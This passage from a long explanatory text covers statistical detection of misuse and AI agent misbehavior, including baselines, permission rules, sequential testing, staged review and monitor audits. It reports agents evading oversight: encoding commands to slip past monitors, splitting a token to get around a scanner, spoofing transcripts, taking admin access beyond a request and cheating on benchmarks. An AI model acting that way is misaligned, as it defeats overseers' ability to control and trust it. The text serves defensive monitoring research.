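The calculation assumes that all five earlier cases were honest. If one of them was misuse, the estimated baseline is too high, and detection falls from 66 to 46 percent. If all five were misuse, detection falls to 1.4 percent, barely above the false-alarm rate. So someone who has always misbehaved looks normal compared with their own past. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this problem in computer networks, where many automated programs run quietly and steadily for long periods. A malicious program that does the same produces no sudden change, and a baseline that keeps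 updating eventually includes it.

The history also has to be current. If a person's honest baseline has risen by 1 since the five scores were recorded, their false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent. If a new job raises the baseline by 3, honest work sets off the alarm 66 percent of the time, the same rate as misuse did before.

How much history a real system needs depends on what it does after an alarm. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied 3.3 million users of a Norwegian telecommunications company's login service. Their detector looks at details such as the network and browser, and for each one it calculates

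probability among all users' logins / probability among this user's logins

If a network accounts for 10 percent of all logins but 80 percent of this user's, dividing the first share by the second gives 0.125, which lowers the risk score. If it accounts for 1 percent of this user's logins, the result is 10, which raises the score. The result is a likelihood ratio under the assumption that an attacker logs in like a randomly chosen user.

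When a login looks risky, the service asks for further proof of identity. Wiefling and colleagues set the detector to stop 99.5 percent of simulated attackers who knew the victim's location, device and browser. After about eight earlier logins, the typical user had to give extra proof less than half the time. Daily users reached that point after four logins, but people who logged in less than once a month were asked almost every time, partly because their browser or network had often changed since the last visit. A request rate near 50 percent would be too high if each request led to an investigation.

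Many users never build up enough login history to show what is normal for them. The median user in the study logged in only twice in about a year. Detecting strong attackers also takes more history. On 87 real account takeovers, the detector caught 78 percent while making few requests of honest users. But catching more than 89 percent at a tolerable request rate required a history of at least 40 logins.

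### Groups and newcomers

A newcomer has no history, so the detector has to estimate their baseline from similar people. Suppose that differences between departments account for three quarters of the variance in baselines. Using the department's average then lets the detector catch 42 percent of a newcomer's misuse instead of 16 percent. For someone with five earlier scores, using that average adds only about one percentage point.

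People in smaller groups are more alike, but the groups' averages are less certain. If the newcomer's department has only two other members, with one score each, the detection rate is 30 percent. As with the student groups, each group also needs its own test cases to verify its false-alarm rate.

One compromise is a hierarchical model, which estimates each group's normal behavior but pulls the estimates for small groups toward the overall average, much as the formula above does for a person with few scores. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) tried several group models on 27 days of login records from 7,504 employees of one company. The detector flagged anyone who logged in to unusually many machines within an hour.

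| Basis for comparison | Hours flagged |
|---|---|
| One baseline for everyone | 1.10% |
| Hour and day of the week | 0.70% |
| Hour, day, company division and login method | 0.60% |
| Hour, day, group found from behavior and login method | 0.57% |

In the test week, the best model would have reduced alarms from about 4,800 to 2,500. Time of day and day of the week accounted for most of the reduction, so simple context can help more than elaborate grouping. Making the model hierarchical barely changed the result. Hawryluk and colleagues had no records of actual attacks, so some of the eliminated alarms could have been real. They also removed employees with fewer than ten observations in the training period, so the results provide little evidence about newcomers.

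### Detecting insiders at Google

Insider threats are a natural use for conditional detection, because the same access can be routine for one employee and alarming for another. Google has used a system called Facade for this since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain that it ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = probability of this access given the employee's context / probability of this access overall

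Suppose a chip-design document accounts for 1 in 10,000 accesses overall, 1 in 100 accesses by chip designers and 1 in a million accesses by sales staff. The lift, which is the group's rate divided by the overall rate, is 100 for a designer and 0.01 for a salesperson, so only the salesperson's access looks suspicious. An access does not look suspicious just because few people open the document.

Facade describes a document by the people who have opened it before, and an employee by their role and the people they meet, review code with or share a manager with. Kantchelian and colleagues trained it without examples of attacks. They treated real accesses as normal and created artificial suspicious ones by pairing an employee with someone else's access. The system doesn't need retraining for new employees or documents, because it can describe both by the people connected to them.

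In a test, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual work. The most suspicious of their 980 recorded accesses ranked among the top 3 in a million. But Google would have had to check thousands of accesses a day to find evidence of most of the simulated attacks. Combining each employee's accesses over a week worked better. At ten investigations a day, the system found three or four of the 15 in a workforce of more than 100,000, or about one for every 40 investigations.

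This is strong evidence that context can make extremely rare targets findable, although the test favored the detector in two ways. The volunteers were told to look outside their usual work, which is what Facade measures, and the calculation assumed that an investigator would recognize every attacker. Facade also cannot detect an employee who steals files that belong to their own job, so Google relies on other defenses for that.

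Kantchelian and colleagues also tested two of the premises discussed above. They added copies of the attack accesses to the training data as if they were normal. With up to four copies, Facade still worked if investigators checked 1 access in 100,000, but with 256 it did worse than chance. A model trained a year before the attacks found the top cases about as well as a new one, though it used up-to-date descriptions of employees and documents. The general relationship between people's roles and the documents they open therefore lasted, even though individual roles had changed.

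Published results from artificial data are less reliable. Many studies use the CERT insider-threat dataset, whose creators generated normal activity by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this activity is far more predictable than that of a real company, so it probably makes false-alarm rates look too low. Even so, many reported rates are around 1 percent, which would mean 100,000 alarms a day at a company with 10 million daily events.

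### Whose history does an AI agent have?

Facade does not cover AI agents, because they have no meetings or managers, but a company can still record other patterns in their behavior. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists useful signs for non-human accounts, such as connecting to a new destination, calling a new service or reading a dataset for the first time. These signs are more useful for an agent that does the same job every night than for a general-purpose agent that gets a new kind of task each morning.

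A clean history is also harder to get for agents. The same model may run thousands of sessions for different people, so any bad habit will appear throughout the records. If a model regularly overstates its success, overstatement will look normal against a baseline built from its own sessions. Comparing it with other models helps only if they don't share the habit.

Sometimes behavior alone cannot show whether activity is legitimate. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an AI agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A detector that uses only behavior must flag both or neither. Whether a company permits the agent depends on its policy, which a longer record of behavior would not reveal.

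### Making legitimate behavior narrower

An organization can also reduce the variation in behavior instead of learning more about it. It can state the task precisely, limit the agent's permissions and write down what is forbidden. In the running example, suppose a narrow assignment reduces the spread of baselines from 2 to 0.5. The detection rate at 1 percent false alarms then rises from 16 to 64 percent, which is almost as large a gain as five earlier scores provide, and no history is needed.

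A clear task also makes it possible to judge acts that would otherwise be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control. Administrators use such roles legitimately every day, but this one clearly exceeded the request.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model compares an agent's riskier actions with what the user authorized and blocks those that go too far. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded a user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger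 but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also tested which context the monitor needs. Given only the agent's actions, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages corrected this. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the monitor perform worse, possibly because the agent's explanations influenced its verdict. More context therefore helps only if it comes from someone entitled to set the task.

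Spelling out what a rule covers can reduce both misses and false alarms. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, had 23 models check synthetic tool calls against rules such as a ban on permanently deleting data. Each rule was at first a single sentence, and Beno then added examples of what it did and did not cover. With the examples, one model's detection rate rose from 89 to 98 percent, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 31 to 5 percent. Changing the detection threshold could not have improved both figures.

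With the fuller rules, the same model's detection rate on newly written scenarios rose from 85 to 96 percent, and it interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check. Language models wrote and labeled all the cases. The fuller rules spelled out distinctions that the labelers had used, so part of the gain came from telling the monitor how the test defined a violation. A company could also tell a monitor how its own policy defines a violation, if it knows where the boundaries are.

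### Where fixed rules work better than scores

A program can apply some rules without judgment, such as by checking whether a payment goes to an approved account or whether a file lies outside the project folder. These deterministic checks always give the same result for the same facts, and an agent's arguments cannot change that result. As with a watermark check, their accuracy does not fall when honest work varies in other ways.

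In a test in *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. A learned classifier blocked 14 of them in its strictest configuration, because it was trained on malicious text rather than agents' actions. With only 50 cases, the rules' true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

A rule also has to check the right details. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must read a landlord's letter and update a standing order for the rent. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the letter to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that lists only permitted tools would allow both. Yet an audit cited in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that, by default, none of three agent frameworks checked the values passed to a tool.

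Sharma and colleagues measured how much unnecessary access various defenses leave open in 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They tested each defense with actions the task did not need, weighted from 1 for harmlessly reading data to 27 for an irreversible act such as a payment. For the results in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 made the defenses' decisions or wrote their rules.

| Defense | Unneeded access left open | Needed actions allowed | Tasks completed without and with it |
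|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 36% | 100% | Not tested |
| Exact tools and values | 0.2% | 91% | Not tested |
| Progent | 10% | 90% | 88% and 88% |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 96% | 86% and 74% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 70% | 87% and 65% |
| AC4A | 11% | 72% | 86% and 51% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | Not measured | 92% and 89% |

The exact rules came from the benchmark's solutions, so they show what is possible when someone already knows every correct step. In practice, a person or a model has to write the rules beforehand. *Progent* (2025) has a language model draft limits from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Without these revisions, it would have left 16 percent of the unneeded access open instead of 10 percent. Progent and AC4A left similar amounts open, but tasks failed far more often under AC4A, so similarly tight security can reduce usefulness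 by different amounts.

Fixed rules cover only what their writers expressed in a form a program can check. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs in which deterministic checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary prose, but that recipient was not on the approved list. The other seven involved ambiguous policies.

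Rules can also leave out context that matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a ban on combining database access with external email or web requests. When the ban applied to every department without exemption, six of the seven permissions it removed had been correct.

The opposite error is missing harm that an agent does through permitted actions. A rule can check that an agent edited only files in its project, but not whether the new code contains a deliberate flaw. In Kezendirane's experiment, two fixed rules caught every known exploit but did not cover the padding trick. *SkillScope* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an action exceeds its task, because that depends on what the task means. Learned scores are most useful after fixed rules have handled the cases that exact facts can settle.

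### The cost for open-ended work

Restrictions interfere least with legitimate work when someone can list the necessary actions in advance, as with a rent payment. Permissions for debugging are harder to specify because the agent may not know which file or website it needs until it has investigated. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes writing such policies as an unsolved problem and notes that detailed permissions are poorly suited to agents that operate a computer or browser through its screen, where a click can have almost any effect.

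Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how access restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. The strictest policy limited network access to approved sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. On others, agents often kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong solution. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so clear instructions might have prevented some of this wasted effort.

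Honest agents run into restrictions too, so a blocked action is weak evidence about an agent's aims, though blocking it can still prevent harm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one blocked action. If nearly all of Gusto's sessions are honest, a block can raise the odds of misbehavior by a factor of about ten at most.

Asking the user about each doubtful action would preserve flexibility, but people stop paying attention to the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 14 percent of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89 percent of the same ones. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Many users also write standing permissions so broad that they allow practically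 any command.

A system could instead learn what each user would permit, which again uses a personal baseline. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted 67 percent of decisions correctly without any of a person's earlier decisions, 78 percent with one to four of them, and 85 percent with the full history. Even with the full history, the model would have shared data in 15 percent of the cases where the person refused.

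This model is the Permission Assistant in the table above, where it had no history. When Sharma and colleagues gave it one, the unneeded access it left open fell from 8 to 2 percent, but the share of needed actions it allowed also fell, from 96 to 88 percent. The history came from the benchmark's correct answers for other tasks, so it was cleaner than a real user's would be. Some real users are also harder to predict than others. The model was right only 49 percent of the time for one person in Wu and colleagues' study, who readily shared travel and health data but usually refused to share financial and social data.

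## Combining evidence: repeated observation, staged review and prevalence estimates

Even when a detector uses the right context, one session or essay often provides too little evidence. The agent monitor that catches 90 percent of bad sessions and flags 5 percent of good ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, per flag. If 1 user in 10,000 misbehaves, a single flag raises the chance that the user is misbehaving to only 0.18 percent. To get more evidence, an organization can watch the same user for longer or pass the case to a better reviewer. If it only needs to know how common misbehavior is, it may not have to decide about any individual user.

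### Adding evidence until it is enough

In sequential testing, the number of observations is not fixed in advance. The best-known version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. As described in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), the test compares two hypotheses, here that a user is honest and that the user is misbehaving. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio of everything observed so far. If the ratio reaches an upper bound U, the tester raises an alarm. If it falls to a lower bound L, the tester clears the user. Otherwise the tester waits for another observation.

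If the observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

total evidence = ln(ratio 1) + ln(ratio 2) + … + ln(ratio n)

For the agent monitor, each flagged session adds ln(18), or 2.9, and each unflagged session adds ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.3. The table shows several flags in a row for a user whose chance of misbehaving was 1 in 10,000 before any flags. It assumes that people who misbehave do so in every session.

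| Flags in a row | Total evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 324 | 3% |
| 3 | 8.7 | 5,832 | 37% |
| 4 | 11.6 | 104,976 | 91% |

The bounds limit the error rates. Any series of observations that reaches U is at least U times as probable for a misbehaving user as for an honest one. Adding up the probabilities of all such series gives D ≥ U × F, where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, so F cannot exceed D/U. The same reasoning limits the miss rate to L × (1 − F). For 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, U is 90 and L is about 0.1, or 4.5 and −2.3 in natural logarithms.

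This approach saves observations because clear cases end early. In the earlier example of social media accounts with a shared baseline, machine texts scored 0.2 higher than human texts on average, and scores had a standard deviation of 1. A test with a fixed number of texts needs about 325 per account to reach these error rates. The sequential test needs about 120 on average for a human account and about 200 for a machine account. If the human and machine score distributions are both fully known, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

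Repeating an ordinary test works less well because if a company recalculates an account's average after every new text and applies a 1 percent threshold each time, every human account will eventually cross the threshold by chance. The D/U limit, by contrast, holds however long the company monitors the account.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing within a single agent run. It uses scores for the agent's steps so far to test whether the run will end in a correct result, and the user sets the false-alarm rate for the whole run. Setting the rate this way would prevent the problem described earlier, where a 5 percent false-alarm rate per tool call became 59 percent per episode. But if the scores have the same distribution in successful and failed runs, no test based on them can do better than guessing.

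The exact behavior of a misbehaving user or agent is usually unknown, so *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible alternatives. This makes the test slower. With ten equally weighted alternatives, the ratio for one that fits perfectly may have to reach 1,000 before the average reaches 100. The agent monitor would then need three flags in a row instead of two.

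### When the observations are correlated

Multiplying by 18 for every flag is correct only if an honest user's flags are independent. Suppose an honest user who has been flagged once, perhaps because their work is unusual, has a 50 percent chance of a flag in each later session. Every flag after the first then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Three flags in a row have a combined ratio of 58 instead of 5,832, and the chance that the user is misbehaving is 0.6 percent instead of 37 percent.

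Calculating each ratio given everything observed before it solves this problem, but requires knowing how strongly the observations depend on each other. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a weaker condition in a test for a rise in the rate of an event. The test's false-alarm guarantee holds without independence if the chance of the event in the next benign case never exceeds a known limit, whatever happened in earlier cases.

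For the agent monitor, that limit must hold even for honest users whose work is unusual. With a limit of 5 percent, two flags in a row give a ratio above 100, but with a limit of 50 percent, it takes eight. The guarantee still holds, but a misbehaving user has far more time to act before being detected. Even an unlimited record may not be enough, because varying baselines cap how much repeated samples can reveal.

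Using several monitors may not provide independent evidence if they all read the same false record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack, found successful spoofing in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. In these cases, agents ran one command while the transcript showed another. The spoofing METR saw was all small in scale, but ten monitors reading such a transcript would all see the same wrong command. A separate network log would be more useful than another monitor of the same transcript.

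### Two stages of review

In staged review, a detector that uses few resources checks every case, and one that uses more checks only the cases the first one flags. Suppose a company has a million sessions, 100 of them bad. Stage one catches 95 percent of bad sessions and flags 5 percent of good ones. Stage two catches 90 percent of the bad sessions it receives and passes some of stage one's false alarms on to human reviewers.

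| Alarms remaining | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After stage two, if it passes 1% of false alarms | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| After stage two, if it passes half of false alarms | 86 | 25,000 | 0.3% |

The 1 percent figure is realistic if the two stages make independent errors. But the good sessions that reach stage two are the ones stage one has already flagged as suspicious. If both stages are language models with similar instructions, both may wrongly flag a session that contains an authorized but alarming command.

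A test of stage two on ordinary sessions can therefore mislead. If stage two flags 1 percent of all good sessions, up to 10,000 of these could be among stage one's false alarms, 20 times as many as if the two stages' errors were independent. For stage two to flag 25,000 of stage one's false alarms, it would have to flag at least 2.5 percent of all good sessions. The company can avoid this uncertainty by testing stage two on a sample of stage one's false alarms.

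Dependence between the stages has much less effect on detection. If stage two would catch 90 percent of all bad sessions, then both stages flag between 85 and 90 of the 100 bad sessions, however their errors are related.

Staging also makes a capable reviewer affordable. If stage one costs a tenth of a cent per session and stage two costs 10 cents, screening a million sessions and sending about 5% of them to stage two costs about $6,000, compared with $100,000 for running stage two on everything. A bad session that stage one misses never reaches stage two, so stage one should flag sessions even on weak evidence.

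Anthropic has built a first check in which the model that had a conversation also assesses it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

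On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false positives. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, not detection of actual harm. If the classifier caught only 80 percent of harmful conversations, self-assessment could have caught anywhere from 62 to 82 percent, depending on how many of the missed ones it flagged. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

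### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. Other monitors, including older models, also read each transcript. The system sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

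The monitors found agents that encoded commands to get past monitoring, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behavior to the agents being too eager to finish their tasks. It had detected no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in actual use.

By July, monitoring individual actions was no longer enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose use of an authentication token, a digital key, was blocked by a security scanner. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that follows the entire session and can halt it until the user has checked it.

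OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more stages. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 an investigative agent and layer 3 an automated investigation, followed by human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

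A high coverage figure does not show how much misbehavior a system misses. The traffic that OpenAI did not cover in March came mainly from custom or local setups, which could differ from the rest. If 0.1 percent of a million sessions are not covered, those 1,000 sessions could include all 100 bad ones in the example above. If monitors find no sabotage in the covered traffic, there may have been none, or the monitors may not have recognized it.

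Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports helps only a little in estimating how much it misses. The March monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees tend to notice obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even if 20 such reports were a random sample of all misbehavior, a monitor that caught all 20 could still have a miss rate of up to 14 percent.

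The July test had a similar limit. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence of improvement on known problems, but the test could not measure how often the safeguards miss problems that nobody has discovered.

### Random audits of unflagged cases

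The direct way to estimate misses is to thoroughly review a random sample of unflagged cases. How well this works depends on the base rate. Suppose 2 percent of a million sessions are bad and the two stages work as in the independent example. About 2,900 bad sessions remain among 982,000 unflagged ones, so an audit of 3,000 would find about nine. That would give a rough but useful estimate of between 1,300 and 5,600 missed sessions in total.

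If only 100 sessions are bad, about 14 remain unflagged, and the same audit would almost certainly find none of them. By the 3/n limit, this result would show only that no more than about 1,000 bad sessions were missed, which is ten times the number in the whole collection. To show that no more than 15 were missed, reviewers would have to audit about 200,000 sessions and find no bad ones.

A company can focus its audits by sampling some groups of sessions more heavily. For example, it might audit 1 in 10 of the sessions that scored just below the threshold and 1 in 1,000 of the others. Each bad session found in the first group counts as 10, and each one in the second as 1,000. Uneven sampling helps if most misses score just below the threshold, but it leaves nearly all the uncertainty about misbehavior that the monitor scores as completely ordinary.

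The auditors also need a better method than that of the monitor they are checking. If the audit uses the same language model and instructions as the monitor, it will miss many of the same cases.

### Searching across many transcripts

Some misbehavior leaves too little evidence in any one transcript to be detected there. A criminal might ask a model in one conversation for a program that encrypts files and saves the key, and in another for a web page demanding a bitcoin to recover encrypted files. Administrators have legitimate reasons to ask about encryption and file recovery, but together these two requests look like preparation for a ransomware attack.

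Checking every possible group of transcripts is impractical, because 600 transcripts contain about 63 trillion groups of six. Even if a reviewer could check them all, a tiny false-alarm rate per group would produce a huge number of false alarms, since many harmless conversations would look suspicious in some combination.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues present Meerkat, a system for narrowing this search. Meerkat first groups similar transcripts into nested clusters. It then gives an AI agent the transcripts, the clusters and a plain-language description of what must not happen. The agent searches promising clusters, compares transcripts and looks for a set that together shows a violation. It scores each transcript by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

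The main test used 100 collections, half about cyberattacks and half about biological misuse. Each contained one harmful project split into six innocent-looking requests, mixed with 20 or 100 times as many benign transcripts. The comparison methods included a monitor that scored each transcript separately, two methods designed to combine evidence across transcripts, and an agent that searched without clusters.

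Stein and colleagues measured average precision. Going down the list from the highest score, they calculated the precision each time they reached one of the six requests, then averaged the results. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking of the larger collections gives about 0.01. On the larger biological collections, Meerkat reached 0.14 with Qwen3.5, while the single-transcript monitor scored close to zero.

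That is much better than chance, but a reviewer would still read many harmless transcripts for each harmful one. Meerkat's advantage over other methods that combine evidence was also not always large. On ten of the larger cyberattack collections, Meerkat had an average precision of 0.10, while one such method, a Bayesian monitor, had 0.11.

In the hardest setting, using about 13 times as many reasoning tokens raised the share of runs with an AUROC above 0.5 from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10. Most runs either did fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.65, or did worse than guessing. A company could run the search several times, but without labels it would not know which runs to trust.

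Stein and colleagues found a smaller but consistent improvement on reward hacking, where one transcript often contains enough evidence. Without clusters, the agent often failed on large collections, so both the sorting step and the agent's reasoning seem to matter.

Meerkat also found problems in real benchmark results, which the researchers confirmed by hand. In 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, they found that the developers' software had supplied answers through a file called AGENTS.md. Replacing the results that referred to this file with those of the next-best entry using the same model lowered the entry's success rate from 81.8 to 71.7 percent and its rank from first to 14th. On CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, 16 of 464 successful runs involved cheating, about four times as many as earlier audits had found.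 Nobody labeled every run, so there may be more cases.

These results are stronger evidence of Meerkat's usefulness than the average precision figures, because a person can check each discovery, but they do not provide a miss rate. Searching a company's real records also raises a privacy problem that searching benchmark transcripts does not, since linking conversations can reveal who took part in them.

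For much larger collections, a language model may be too expensive even if it only guides the search. Dar argues that having one read every transcript is prohibitive at production volumes. With Taxi, the system described earlier, engineers first narrow the records using clusters and text searches, so a language model reads only a selected sample. Taxi would still need extra work to handle a case with several agents, like the Hugging Face attack. In that case, METR had to analyze the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared, using roughly $400,000 of AI credits.

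### Estimating how common something is

A company may want to know whether misbehavior is becoming more common without identifying every case. It can do this with an imperfect detector if it knows the error rates. If p is the true rate of misbehavior, the flagged rate is pD + (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate − F)/(D − F)

Suppose a monitor flags 6.7 percent of sessions, catches 90 percent of bad ones and flags 5 percent of good ones. The estimated share of bad sessions is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. If the false-alarm rate is really 6 percent, the estimate falls to 0.8 percent. If the false-alarm rate is above 6.7 percent, the estimate is negative, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

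Errors in the detection rate matter much less when targets are rare. Lowering the assumed detection rate from 90 to 80 percent would raise the prevalence estimate only from 2 to 2.3 percent.

The company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate very accurately. If it tested 1,014 benign transcripts, the number in METR's MALT dataset, and found 51 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 6.5 percent. The estimated rate of misbehavior would then range from 3.4 down to 0.2 percent, even if the company monitored a million sessions. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 180,000 benign sessions.

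A stricter threshold is often better for estimating prevalence. Suppose the monitor catches only half of bad sessions but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If 2 percent of sessions are bad, it flags about 1.1 percent of all sessions. If the false-alarm rate is actually 0.2 percent, the estimate based on that 1.1 percent falls only from 2 to 1.8 percent. Missing many cases does little harm to the estimate, as long as the company knows roughly what share it misses.

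For AI monitors like those Hall and Thompson tested, the formula works only if the measured error rates also apply to the company's own traffic. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a change in the kind of honest work being done could be mistaken for a change in the amount of misbehavior.

Reviewing random samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions avoids this assumption. If reviewers find that 27 percent of the flagged sessions and 0.2 percent of the others are bad, the estimated prevalence is 0.067 × 0.27 + 0.933 × 0.002, or 2 percent. The company doesn't need to estimate D or F separately, but it needs reviewers who can recognize a bad session.

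A random sample can also be informative without any detector. METR randomly sampled 30 agent transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent. That is 30 percent of the sample, but with so few transcripts, the true share could plausibly be between 15 and 49 percent.

### The share of machine-written text in a collection

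The same calculation applies to machine-written text. Pangram flagged 15 percent of the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues examined. If its false-alarm rate has stayed near zero, the share with machine-influenced wording is about 15 percent using the 97 percent detection rate for fully machine-written abstracts, or about 23 percent using the 64 percent rate for polished ones.

These estimates are valid only if scientists who don't use chatbots still write as they did ten years ago. If the false-alarm rate for their writing has risen to 5 percent, the range falls to between 11 and 17 percent. The evidence is clearer in the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. The share of applicants flagged rose from almost none to 56 percent within a few years, which a gradual change in human style could hardly explain.

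Evidence that is almost useless for judging a single text can still be used to estimate the machine-written share of a whole collection. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human texts and 11 percent of machine texts. If it appears in 3 percent of 100,000 texts, the formula gives a machine share of (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.11 − 0.01), or 20 percent, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. Yet the word is missing from 89 percent of the machine texts, and 27 percent of the texts that contain it are human. The estimate works because the formula corrects for the human texts that contain the word without having to identify them.

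Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 essays at a university are machine-written, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and flags 5 percent of the human ones. It flags 2,200 essays, and correcting that count for the detector's error rates gives the true machine share of 20 percent. If the university accused every student whose essay was flagged, 400 of the accusations would be false. It could still use the estimate to decide whether to change its assignments for everyone.
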